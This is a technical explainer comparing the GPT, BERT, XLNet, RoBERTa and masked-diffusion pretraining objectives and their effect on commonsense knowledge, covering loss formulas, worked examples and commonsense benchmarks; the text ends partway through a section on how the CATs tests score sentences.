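# Pretraining objectives and commonsense knowledge in language models

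## Three ways to pretrain a language model, and how commonsense is tested

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers usually build one in two stages. First they pretrain a neural network on a large body of raw text by making it predict some parts of the text from other parts. Then they adapt the network to a particular use, such as answering questions. The prediction task in the first stage is called the pretraining objective. It is expressed as a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are and that training reduces.

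Three pretraining objectives competed in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI's GPT predicts each word from the words before it. Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa predict hidden words from the text on both sides. XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, predicts words in a random order. GPT's approach has since become the usual one for large models. Xiao and Zhu write in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026) that, at scale, models pick up broad knowledge of language and the world by learning to predict the next piece of text. It is hard to tell whether the objective affects how much everyday knowledge a model picks up, because models with different objectives nearly always differ in other ways too.

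### Tokens and attention masks

Models process text as tokens. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. For example, BERT splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". Token counts are therefore higher than word counts, and they depend on the splitting method.

All the models named above are transformers, a type of neural network that keeps one list of numbers (a vector) for each position in the text. In each of its many layers, the network updates every position's vector by taking a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, an operation called attention. The attention mask is a grid that determines which positions can contribute to each average, and the rest get a weight of zero.

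GPT's mask lets each position use information only from itself and positions to its left. BERT has no such restriction, so every visible token's vector can take in information from both directions, which is called bidirectional attention. But if the network can see the whole text during training, the word it is supposed to predict is already in the input, and the prediction becomes trivial, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues point out in *BERT* (2018). Some of the input therefore has to be hidden.

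### The three losses

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) writes the three objectives in one notation, as quantities to maximise, and adding a minus sign turns them into losses. The text is a sequence of $T$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability it gives to a token.

The autoregressive loss, which GPT uses, is

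$$L_{\text{AR}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ means all tokens before position $t$. The sum runs over every token in the text. Each term is small when the network gave the true token a high probability: a probability of one half costs 0.69, and one of a hundredth costs 4.6.

The masked loss, which BERT and RoBERTa use, is

$$L_{\text{masked}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \hat{x}).$$

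Here $\hat{x}$ is the text with some tokens hidden, and $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is hidden and 0 otherwise. Only the hidden tokens count towards the loss, and the network predicts each of them separately, as if they were independent given the visible text. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did this because the mask symbol never appears after pretraining, and a network that had learned to make predictions only at mask symbols would be poorly prepared for ordinary text.

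The permutation loss, which XLNet uses, is

$$L_{\text{perm}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T!}\sum_{\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(k)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(k-1)}\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an ordering of the positions 1 to $T$, and $\sigma(k)$ is the $k$-th position in it. The outer sum runs over all $T!$ possible orderings, and dividing by $T!$ turns it into an average. There are too many orderings to go through, so training draws one at random each time. The ordering $\sigma$, called the factorization order, is the order in which the probability of the whole text splits into predictions of single tokens. If $\sigma$ were always $1, 2, \dots, T$, the formula would reduce to the autoregressive loss.

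XLNet keeps each token's original position and changes only the attention mask, so that a token can attend only to tokens earlier in the sampled order, wherever they appear in the sentence. It also needs a second set of vectors (two-stream attention) that encode the position being predicted but not the word there. Yang and colleagues found the full loss slow to optimise, so they trained the large XLNet to predict only roughly the last sixth of the tokens in each order, which have the most context.

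Devlin and colleagues use the example sentence "my dog is hairy", which is short enough to go through in full. Each blank marks a word the model cannot use.

| Objective | Text available to the model | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | (nothing) | my |
| | my | dog |
| | my dog | is |
| | my dog is | hairy |
| Masked, with "dog" hidden | my ___ is hairy | dog |
| Permutation, in the order hairy, is, my, dog | ___ ___ ___ ___ | hairy |
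| | ___ ___ ___ hairy | is |
| | ___ ___ is hairy | my |
| | my ___ is hairy | dog |

The autoregressive model, GPT, predicts "dog" from "my" alone, where almost any noun would fit. It learns the link between dogs and hair later, when it predicts "hairy" from "my dog is". The masked model learns the link in the other direction, by predicting "dog" from "my" and "is hairy". On another pass, it may mask "hairy" instead, which makes its task the same as GPT's last step. In this example, the permutation model's final step is the same as the masked model's prediction of "dog", but other orders would give it other combinations of context and target words.

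Both the masked and the permutation objective provide bidirectional context, so a prediction can use text on both sides of its target. However, they yield fewer predictions per pass over the text. BERT is trained to predict 15% of the tokens in its input, while GPT is trained to predict all of them. Devlin and colleagues found that the masked objective takes somewhat longer to converge.

Masked diffusion is a more recent masked objective in which the share of hidden tokens is chosen at random for each training text and can be as high as 100%. A model trained this way can also generate text by starting with a row of masks and filling them in over several steps.

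### Fine-tuning and zero-shot testing

Researchers have two main ways to get test answers from a model pretrained to predict tokens. The first is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on labelled examples of the task. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced GPT. They joined the question to each possible answer and ran every combination through the network. A small added output layer turned the results into a probability for each answer. Training adjusted the new layer and the old network together, and three passes over the labelled examples were enough for most tasks.

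The second way is the zero-shot test. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, defines it as testing a pretrained model without changing its parameters or architecture. The tester rewrites the task as text and looks at the probabilities the model assigns. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a restaurant review followed by the words "I'm". If the model continues with "happy" or "glad", the review counts as positive.

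Fine-tuned and zero-shot scores measure somewhat different things. A fine-tuned score reflects what the model learned both in pretraining and from the labelled examples, which can number in the tens of thousands. A zero-shot score involves no training on labelled examples, but it depends on how the tester turns token probabilities into a choice, which is less straightforward for a masked model than for an autoregressive one.

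### Five models and their training text

Most early evidence on commonsense comes from previously released models. The table lists the sizes researchers compared most often. GPT-2 also came in larger versions, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Objective | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | autoregressive | about 110M | about 0.8B tokens: books |
| GPT-2 base and medium (2019) | autoregressive | 124M and 355M | 40GB: web pages, without Wikipedia |
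| BERT base and large (2018) | masked, plus a sentence-pair task | 110M and 340M | 13 to 16GB: books and Wikipedia |
| XLNet base (2019) | permutation | about 117M | same as BERT in the paper; probably more in the released model |
| XLNet large (2019) | permutation | about 340M | 33B tokens: books, Wikipedia, news, web pages |
| RoBERTa base and large (2019) | masked | about 125M and 355M | 160GB: books, Wikipedia, news, web pages, stories |

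The GPT-2 paper gives 117M and 345M parameters for the two smaller models, but OpenAI later corrected these counts. BERT's training text is 13GB or 16GB, depending on who cleaned it. Liu, Ott and colleagues report in *RoBERTa* that the large XLNet was trained on 126GB, but the corpora that Yang and colleagues list add up to 158GB. GPT's books would come to perhaps 3 or 4GB at BERT's ratio of gigabytes to words, so RoBERTa had at least forty times as much text as GPT.

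The released XLNet base model was probably not trained on the same text as BERT. If it had been, the two would be a rare pair that differs in objective but not in training text. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which tested the released models, states that the training data was the same. However, XLNet's developers, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), say in the notes to their released code that the public XLNet base was trained on the "full data" and differs from the one in their paper. A description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *XLNet (base-sized model)*, lists only books and Wikipedia, but the site's staff wrote it. The developers' account is more reliable because they trained the model.

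No two rows of the table differ only in objective. GPT and BERT base come closest, because Devlin and colleagues deliberately made BERT base the same size as GPT and kept many other design choices the same. But BERT was trained on Wikipedia as well as the books, and each of its million training steps covered four times as many words as a GPT step. It was also trained on a second task, next-sentence prediction, in which the model predicts whether one passage followed another in the original text.

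The cleanest comparison is between BERT and RoBERTa, which keeps BERT's masked objective but changes most of the rest of the training. Liu and colleagues dropped next-sentence prediction, chose a new set of hidden tokens each time the model saw a text, used ten times the data, and trained on about sixteen times as many sequences. If RoBERTa beats BERT on a commonsense test, the direction of prediction cannot be the reason.

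RoBERTa was trained on more text than GPT and BERT, and also on a kind of text they lacked. One of its sources, Stories, is a 31GB collection of web documents that earlier researchers had selected for their similarity to the Winograd schemas, a commonsense test.

### What counts as commonsense

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everybody knows about ordinary life, such as how objects behave, how long things take, what people want and how they treat one another. Zhou and colleagues use an older definition of it as "a huge portion of human experience", covering spatial, physical, social, temporal and psychological matters. It differs from encyclopedic knowledge, such as a composer's birthplace, which most people would have to look up.

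Readers constantly use commonsense knowledge without noticing, such as when grammar doesn't help them work out what a pronoun refers to. Zhou and colleagues give the example "the dog cannot cross the street because it is too ___". If the missing word is "timid", "it" refers to the dog. With "wide", the pronoun refers to the street, and with "dark", it refers to neither.

Zhou and colleagues divide commonsense ability into having basic knowledge and reasoning with it. Knowing that water runs downhill is basic knowledge, while connecting this with gravity takes reasoning. A model may know that elephants are bigger than fridges and still fail to use that fact to explain why nobody keeps an elephant in one. The two abilities are hard to distinguish in a test, because a model that gives the right explanation may have worked it out, or its training text may have contained something very similar.

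### The tests

Zhou and colleagues combined seven tests into CATs (commonsense ability tests) and recast them in one zero-shot format. Each item becomes two or more complete texts, one of which makes sense. The model scores each text based on its token probabilities, and the text with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

Sense Making is the simplest of these tests. The two sentences in each item usually differ by a single word, as in "money can be used for buying cars" and "money can be used for buying stars". This comes close to testing knowledge alone, and random guessing would get half the items right.

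The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 sentences, each with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." The task is to say what the pronoun refers to. For CATs, Zhou and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate, so the model compares a sentence in which the trophy is too large with one in which the suitcase is too large. To choose correctly, the model needs a fact about containers and a small inference from it.

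*SWAG* tests whether a model can choose what happens next from four options. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built its 113,000 questions from pairs of consecutive video captions. In one, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano, and the right continuation is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In the wrong ones, she smiles with someone while music plays, watches dancers from the crowd, or sits on a bench as her sister plays with a doll. The researchers generated the wrong endings with a language model, kept those that simple classifiers could not tell from real endings by style, and had people check the result. About 73,000 of the questions are training examples, so SWAG suits fine-tuning as well as zero-shot use. Its successor, HellaSwag, has the same format but requires more steps of inference.

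The other three tests in CATs lean further towards reasoning:

- Conjunction Acceptability swaps the linking word in a sentence. A lawyer asks a witness a question, "but" the witness is reluctant to answer, or "and" the witness is reluctant to answer.
- Sense Making with Reasoning starts from an absurd statement, such as that someone put an elephant into the fridge, and offers three reasons why it is absurd. One is that elephants are much bigger than fridges, another that they are usually gray.
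- Argument Reasoning Comprehension supplies a claim and a reason, and asks which of two assumptions connects them. People can choose not to use Google, so Google is not a harmful monopoly; this follows only if other search engines do not redirect to Google.

Three further tests are common in later work. Each PIQA question gives a practical goal and two proposed ways of reaching it, and the model must choose the one that would physically work. WinoGrande is a much larger collection in the style of the Winograd schemas, with a blank in each sentence and two candidates to fill it. CommonsenseQA consists of short questions about everyday concepts, each with five possible answers.

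## What each objective allows a model to represent in theory

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text into predictions of single tokens. For a text of two tokens it reads

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2).$$

The first product runs from left to right and the second from right to left, and both give the same number. Longer texts need one factor per token, and the tokens can be taken in any order. A left-to-right model such as GPT supplies the factors of the first product. If all its predictions are exact, multiplying them gives the true probability of every possible text, known as the joint distribution. Every other probability about the text follows from this distribution, including the probability of earlier words given later ones. So a model trained with the autoregressive objective can in principle represent any commonsense knowledge,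 though some inferences are laborious to extract.

### Inferring a cause from its effect

Suppose that texts have only two words. The first is "glass" or "ball" and the second is "shattered" or "bounced". Balls come up more often, so $p(\text{glass}) = 0.2$ and $p(\text{ball}) = 0.8$. Half of the glasses shatter, so $p(\text{shattered} \mid \text{glass}) = 0.5$, but only one ball in a hundred does, so $p(\text{shattered} \mid \text{ball}) = 0.01$. A perfect left-to-right model then gives the four possible texts these probabilities:

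| Text | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| glass shattered | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.100 |
| glass bounced | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.100 |
| ball shattered | 0.8 × 0.01 | 0.008 |
| ball bounced | 0.8 × 0.99 | 0.792 |

A reader who learns only that something shattered should conclude that it was probably a glass:

$$p(\text{glass} \mid \text{shattered}) = \frac{0.100}{0.100 + 0.008} \approx 0.93.$$

This figure follows from the left-to-right model's probabilities, but the model never outputs it. The model predicts the first word only before any other word is available, and gives "glass" a probability of 0.2. To get the backward answer, a tester has to run the model on "glass shattered" and "ball shattered" and compare the scores, 0.100 and 0.008. This is easy when the test supplies the candidates, as the tests in CATs do, although scoring sentences has other complications in practice. Without candidates,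 the tester would have to try every word in the vocabulary, or every pair of words if two were missing.

Given "___ shattered", a perfect masked model assigns "glass" a probability of 0.93 in one step. It does not directly output the probability of the whole text, but its predictions determine that too. In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) use a theorem from statistics to reconstruct the joint distribution from predictions of each token given all the others, provided that those predictions are consistent with one another. In the example, the masked model's predictions make "glass shattered" 12.5 times as likely as "ball shattered", "glass bounced" as likely as "glass shattered", and "ball bounced" 99 times as likely as "ball shattered". If "ball shattered" has a weight of 1, the two "glass" texts therefore each have a weight of 12.5, and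 "ball bounced" has a weight of 99. Dividing each weight by their sum, 125, gives the probabilities in the table.

With perfect predictions, all three objectives lead to the same information about which texts are likely, but the network's internal vectors still differ in what they contain. Yang and colleagues give the example "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead", followed by the question of who sings for Radiohead. In a left-to-right model, the vectors for "Thom Yorke" cannot contain anything about Radiohead, because the band's name comes later. A fine-tuned output layer that picks the answer from each token's vector therefore lacks the information to identify Thom Yorke as the singer. This is a limit of that way of reading out an answer, since the same model could still write the name after the question.

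The chain rule covers backward inference only within a text as written. It does not guarantee that a model trained on a fact stated in one order can state it in the other, and the failure to do so is known as the reversal curse.

### What masking costs

The independence assumption in masked training, which predicts each hidden token separately, ignores any links between those tokens. Yang and colleagues show the effect with the sentence "New York is a city". Suppose that both BERT and XLNet have to predict "New" and "York" from "is a city", and that XLNet's sampled order puts "New" before "York". With $v$ for the visible words "is a city", their losses are

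$$L_{\text{BERT}} = -\log p(\text{New} \mid v) - \log p(\text{York} \mid v),$$

$$L_{\text{XLNet}} = -\log p(\text{New} \mid v) - \log p(\text{York} \mid v, \text{New}).$$

Only XLNet can use "New" to predict "York". If the sentence could equally well have been about Los Angeles, the best BERT can do is give each possible first word and each possible second word a probability of one half. It then gives "New Angeles", a city that doesn't exist, a probability of one quarter, the same as "New York".

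Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, gives an exact formula for the average loss that separate prediction adds, even when each separate prediction is perfect:

$$\text{added loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} H(h_j \mid v) - H(h_1, \dots, h_n \mid v).$$

Here $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the hidden tokens and $v$ is again the visible text. $H$ is the entropy, which equals the average loss of a perfect predictor. The sum is therefore the loss from predicting the hidden tokens separately, and the last term is the loss from predicting them jointly. With both words of the glass and ball example hidden, the sum is 0.84 and the last term is 0.68, so predicting separately adds a loss of 0.16. This is enough to reverse which outcome the model treats as more likely. Separate predictions give "ball shattered" a probability of 0.086 and "glass shattered" only 0.022, although "glass shattered" is really 12.5 times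 as likely.

*Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) reports this effect in a model trained on artificial letter sequences. Even with sufficient training, the model output probabilities for each hidden letter separately and lost the information about which letters went together at the start of the sequence.

Torroba Hennigen and Kim measured the effect of predicting hidden tokens separately on real sentences. They hid two tokens at a time in 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. They compared BERT's separate predictions with a joint distribution built to match, as closely as possible, what BERT predicts when only one of the two tokens is hidden. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On one dataset, the joint distribution reduced BERT base's perplexity on adjacent tokens from 74.7 to 21.6, making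 the true pair about twelve times as likely. The gain was smaller for pairs at random positions, where perplexity fell from 19.0 to 12.7 and the true pair became just over twice as likely.

This result also weakens the case against BERT, because the better joint distribution came from BERT's own predictions. The network had learned the links between neighbouring words, and its output omitted them only when both words were hidden. When "York" is hidden in training, "New" remains visible about 85% of the time, so BERT has many chances to learn the connection. Yang and colleagues claim only that, for a given set of hidden tokens, XLNet's loss covers every dependency that BERT's covers, plus those among the hidden tokens themselves. XLNet therefore gets more training signal from each text, but BERT may still learn the same dependencies from other texts or other passes.

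A commonsense test that hides a single word avoids the independence problem altogether, since there is no second hidden token to ignore.

Another drawback of BERT's objective is that it uses a mask symbol, which ordinary text lacks. BERT reduces this mismatch by leaving some of the tokens chosen for prediction unchanged, but Yang and colleagues object that it can do this only rarely, because otherwise the network could solve the task by copying. The mismatch matters most in fine-tuning, where the mask symbol is absent. A zero-shot test with a blank does include the symbol, but usually only once, whereas a full pretraining input of 512 tokens has about 77 hidden tokens.

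A left-to-right model makes 511 predictions from the same text, one for each token after the first, while BERT makes 77. This comparison somewhat overstates the left-to-right model's advantage, because many of its early predictions are based on little context.

### Predictions that fit no joint distribution

The probabilities in a left-to-right model are always consistent with each other. If training moves $p(\text{shattered} \mid \text{ball})$ from 0.01 to 0.02, the probability of "ball shattered" rises to 0.016, and the implied $p(\text{glass} \mid \text{shattered})$ falls to 0.86. These new values are wrong but still consistent. A masked model predicts in both directions, and its design does not ensure that a change in one direction produces a matching change in the other.

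Odds ratios make such a contradiction visible. The odds of shattering are the probability of "shattered" divided by that of "bounced". They are 1 for a glass and 0.01/0.99 for a ball, so the ratio between them is 99. In the backward direction, the odds that the object was a glass are 12.5 if it shattered and 0.126 if it bounced, and the ratio is 99 again. The two ratios have to agree, because both equal the same combination of joint probabilities:

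$$\frac{p(\text{glass shattered})\;p(\text{ball bounced})}{p(\text{glass bounced})\;p(\text{ball shattered})} = \frac{0.100 \times 0.792}{0.100 \times 0.008} = 99.$$

If a masked model instead assigns $p(\text{shattered} \mid \text{ball})$ a value of 0.02 and its backward predictions stay the same, the forward ratio becomes $(0.5/0.5)/(0.02/0.98) = 49$. The backward ratio is still 99, so no joint distribution can produce both.

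*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains the problem by counting free numbers. Three fix the joint distribution of the four texts, because the four probabilities must sum to 1. A left-to-right model supplies three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model with one hidden word supplies four, two in each direction, and the extra number allows the odds ratios to disagree. For texts of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the joint distribution has $V^L - 1$ free numbers, while the masked model supplies $L(V^L - V^{L-1})$, or roughly $L$ times as many.

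Young and colleagues then tested RoBERTa. They collected 7,431 sets of four word pairs that fit the same context, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs" in a sentence about common pets. For each set, they calculated what one of eight predictions should be, given the other seven, and compared it with RoBERTa's actual output. The logarithms of the two probabilities differed by 0.84 on average for the base model and 0.79 for the large one, so one probability was typically more than twice the other, slightly worse than the doubling in the glass and ball example. The exact figures depend on how the researchers picked the alternative words, a procedure they call "somewhat unprincipled".

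Inconsistency can change answers as well as probabilities. Young and colleagues tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to fill in masked stretches of text, on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, varying which tokens they hid. In one variant, they hid the last few words of the question along with the answer, then supplied those words as the start of the output, so the model had the same information. Its answers to two versions of a question differed 14% of the time on average. Choosing the most confident answer across versions improved accuracy, which suggests that different masks drew out partly different knowledge.

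Masking does not by itself make a model inconsistent. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, point out that a masked model based on counts of short word sequences would always be consistent, because all its predictions come from the same counts. Kim proves a more general version: a masked model that predicts perfectly from every possible set of visible tokens gives a text the same probability in every order. The contradictions in real models must therefore come from the limited size of the network, patterns of hidden tokens that training rarely covered, or imperfect optimisation. Kim's paper has no experiments that separate these causes.

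There is some evidence that consistency and accuracy go together. In several of Torroba Hennigen and Kim's comparisons, forcing BERT's predictions to fit a joint distribution also improved its predictions of single tokens, in one case lowering perplexity from 11.2 to 10.8. In other comparisons, it made single-token predictions slightly worse.

### How permutation training works

XLNet's permutation objective was meant to provide bidirectional context without the independence assumption. For the sentence "the old glass shattered loudly" and the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the network first predicts "glass" with no context, then "the" from "glass", and then "loudly" from those two. It next predicts "old" from those three words, and finally "shattered" from the other four. By the chain rule, multiplying the five probabilities gives a probability for the whole sentence.

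A standard transformer fails at the fourth step. It would predict the next token from a vector that summarises "glass", "the" and "loudly" and includes their positions, but not the position to be predicted. In the order 3, 1, 5, 4, 2, the fourth target is the word after "glass" instead of the word before it, yet the network's input is identical. Yang and colleagues show that it would therefore give the same probabilities in both cases, even though one target is an adjective and the other a verb. Left-to-right models don't have this problem because they always predict the word immediately after the ones they have read.

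The network therefore needs the target position as an input, which creates a conflict. While position 2 is the target, its vector must not contain the word "old", or the network could copy the answer. One step later the target is position 4, and the vector at position 2 must contain "old" because the word is now part of the context.

XLNet resolves this by keeping two vectors for each position, an arrangement called two-stream attention:

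- The content vector starts out as the numerical representation of the word itself. In each layer it draws on its own position and on the positions earlier in the order.
- The query vector starts out as a learned vector that is the same for every position. It draws on the content vectors of positions earlier in the order, but never on the content of its own. It can tell where it is because XLNet's attention takes the distance between positions into account.

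The network predicts from the query vector in the last layer and never needs the mask symbol. Both streams use the same parameters, so researchers can discard the query vectors after pretraining and fine-tune the rest like a normal transformer.

The first steps in an order are very hard, since the network has to guess words with hardly any context. This is why Yang and colleagues trained XLNet only on the end of each order. If they cut the order after step $c$, the loss is

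$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{k=c+1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(k)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(k-1)}\big)\right], \qquad T - c \approx \frac{T}{K}.$$

$\mathbb{E}_\sigma$ is the average over random orders. The large XLNet uses $K = 6$, so about 85 of 512 tokens count towards the loss, slightly more than BERT's 77.

This shortcut makes XLNet much more like BERT than it would be under the full permutation loss. Every target has at least about five-sixths of the text as context. If only the last step of the example order counts, the network has to predict "shattered" from "the old glass ___ loudly", which is an ordinary masked prediction. The main remaining difference is that XLNet can use earlier targets to predict later ones. Yang and colleagues took advantage of this by choosing runs of up to five consecutive tokens as targets, since BERT's independence assumption causes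 the most error for neighbouring tokens.

Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning*, describe XLNet's training as masked prediction with random attention masks. BERT hides a word by replacing it with a symbol, while XLNet sets the attention weights leading to it to zero. XLNet's random order also limits the information available to the context words. In the example, the content vector for "the" can include information from "glass" but not "loudly", whereas in BERT the vector for each visible word can include information from all the others. Kong and colleagues show that both objectives maximise a lower bound on the mutual information between a word and its context, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They attribute the differences between the models to the network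 and the choice of hidden words. On this reading, there is little reason to expect the two models to acquire very different knowledge from the same text, though one could still learn faster.

### Masked diffusion as an average over orders

Masked diffusion comes closer to the full permutation loss than XLNet does, although it uses mask symbols and ordinary bidirectional attention. If $r$ is the randomly drawn probability with which it hides each token of a text, the loss is

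$$L_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right].$$

Dividing by $r$ makes up for the smaller number of predictions when few tokens are hidden. It also has a less obvious effect, which the text "glass shattered" is short enough to show. Both words are hidden with probability $r^2$. After division by $r$, this case has a weight of $r$, which averages to one half over all values of $r$. Only "glass" is hidden with probability $r(1-r)$, which gives a weight of $1-r$ and again an average of one half. The same goes for "shattered". Adding up the cases gives

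$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log p(\text{glass}) - \log p(\text{shattered} \mid \text{glass})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log p(\text{shattered}) - \log p(\text{glass} \mid \text{shattered})\big].$$

The first bracket is the left-to-right loss and the second is the right-to-left loss, so the total is the average over the two possible orders. For longer texts, the masked diffusion loss likewise equals the expected loss along a uniformly random order, as Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) state formally in *DUEL*. This average does not require the independence assumption, because a model that fills in one token at a time can use each token when predicting the next. The assumption applies again when the model fills in several tokens in the same step to save time.

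*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes left-to-right prediction as just one of the many orderings that a masked diffusion model is trained on. This variety lets the model learn more from each text, but it also gives the model more prediction tasks to learn. In "my dog is hairy", a left-to-right model has four tasks, one per word. A masked diffusion model may have to predict each word from any subset of the other three, which makes 32 tasks. For $L$ tokens the number is $L \times 2^{L-1}$, and one network with a fixed number of parameters has to handle all of them.

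The average over orders is also only an upper bound on the loss for the whole text. The two are equal only if the model gives the text the same probability in every order, which trained models do not. Turok and colleagues note that a single masked diffusion network defines a different distribution over texts for each rule about which position to fill in next. For MDLM, one such model, the usual bound corresponded to a perplexity of 22.98 on held-out web text, while the exact value was 21.86 when the model filled in its most confident predictions first within short blocks. The probability a masked diffusion model assigns to a sentence therefore depends partly on the order in which a tester reveals the words.

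### Formal results on reasoning and learning from examples

Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, prove that a masked diffusion model can solve every problem that chain of thought can, if it fills in tokens in an ideal order. In chain of thought, a left-to-right model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Masked diffusion takes the same number of steps but may need space for quadratically more tokens.

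Masked diffusion can be faster than chain of thought when parts of a problem can be solved in parallel. One example is recognising a regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, such as all strings with an even number of ones. Svete and Sabharwal show that masked diffusion can recognise any regular language in a number of steps that grows logarithmically with input length. Chain of thought cannot recognise all regular languages in so few steps, assuming a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory. Svete and Sabharwal expect no such advantage for problems where each result depends on earlier ones, such as computing the output of a general logic circuit.

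If the number of steps stays fixed however long the input is, masked diffusion is no more powerful than a standard transformer that answers in a single pass. BERT's one-step predictions are an example. The proofs also assume a good deal:

- The network stores numbers with fixed precision, and its vectors grow longer with the logarithm of the input length.
- The signals that mark each position supply some results, such as divisions, that the network could not compute itself.
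- An ideal planner chooses which positions to fill in, and may go back and change them, while an ideal predictor supplies the tokens.

The planner is essential. Svete and Sabharwal prove that a model that fills in positions in random order and predicts each one perfectly can solve only what a single pass can solve. A random order may put the final answer first, so the model can predict perfectly only if the problem can be solved without intermediate steps. Their results show what a model could achieve with some setting of its parameters, but not whether training would find that setting. The problems are also formal and have exact answers, so the results are relevant to the reasoning in commonsense tests but hardly at all to knowledge such as what happens to a falling glass.

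In-context learning is the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Most theory about it covers left-to-right models. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, put both objectives into the same framework. Each task consists of pairs of inputs and outputs. The autoregressive version predicts an output from the pairs before it, and the masked version predicts it from all the other pairs. For both, they prove that the average error, beyond that of the best available predictor, is at most of the order

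$$T^{-1/s} + N^{-1/d} + k^{-1/d} + N^{-1}.$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of training tasks, $N$ is the number of examples per training task, and $k$ is the number of examples at test time. The exponents depend on $s$, which measures how varied the tasks are, and $d$, the combined number of dimensions of an input and output. Under this bound, more examples at test time help at the same rate for either objective.

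But an upper bound of the same order does not mean equal performance, since the true errors could differ and the constants are unspecified. The assumptions also remove much of what distinguishes the objectives on real text. The examples are independent draws from the same source, their order carries no information, and the network has no position signals. A small change in the examples or the query can change the prediction only slightly. The masked version hides one output at a time, unlike BERT. In supporting experiments by Liu, Xie and colleagues, a masked model performed about as well as a GPT-2-style model, but the task was to learn artificial mathematical functions.

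### What training on real text adds

Trained models can fall short of ideal ones even in arithmetic. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, trained a small masked diffusion model to add 32-digit numbers and tested it on sums in which a carry passes through at least 28 columns. The model got every sum right when it filled in the digits from right to left, but got 0.8% of them wrong when it started with its most confident predictions, as such models usually do. An ideal model would have been right in either order, but this one sometimes committed to a digit with high confidence before it had worked out the carry.

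LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, made the same kind of mistake. It failed on 8.5% of such sums when it filled in the answer in order of confidence, and on none when it worked from right to left. Training details also affected the error rate. A variant of the small model that was trained on partly completed answers, filled in by order of confidence, failed on 9.2% of the long carries, more than ten times as many as the original. Both versions had the same architecture, training examples, number of updates and objective, which was to predict hidden digits.

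Everyday knowledge is also difficult to learn because much of it concerns events that texts rarely mention. Suppose a left-to-right model puts $p(\text{shattered} \mid \text{ball})$ at 0.03 instead of 0.01. Its average loss rises by only 0.007, or about 1%, so training does little to correct the error. Yet the implied $p(\text{glass} \mid \text{shattered})$ drops from 0.93 to 0.81. A masked model is trained directly on the backward prediction, but this hardly helps, because only about one text in nine contains "shattered" and the same error in the backward prediction adds just 0.006 to the average loss.

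The theorems don't determine how quickly real training removes such errors, or whether learning to predict "shattered" from "glass" also helps the model predict "glass" from "shattered". Both depend on how the network shares its parameters between the two tasks, how often the training text mentions things breaking, and how long training lasts.

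## Comparing released models on commonsense tests

The simplest way to compare the three objectives is to give released models the same tests. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2019 with nine models: GPT, and two sizes each of GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. They concluded that all three ways of predicting text teach a model some commonsense knowledge, and that bidirectional context and a larger training set are "bonuses". Their results only partly support the claim about bonuses, because most pairs of models differ in several respects at once and some contradict it.

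### How CATs scores a sentence

CATs has seven tests but eight sets of results, because Argument Reasoning Comprehension (ARCT) comes in two versions. ARCT1 is the original test, and ARCT2 adds negated versions of its items so that particular words no longer reveal the answer. Zhou and colleagues created a new test, Conjunction Acceptability, by replacing the linking word in each of 189 Winograd sentences. They kept only the video-based items from HellaSwag to make it comparable with SWAG.

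Each model scores a sentence $S$ of $n$ words by the average log-probability of its words:

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(w_k \mid \text{context}_k).$$

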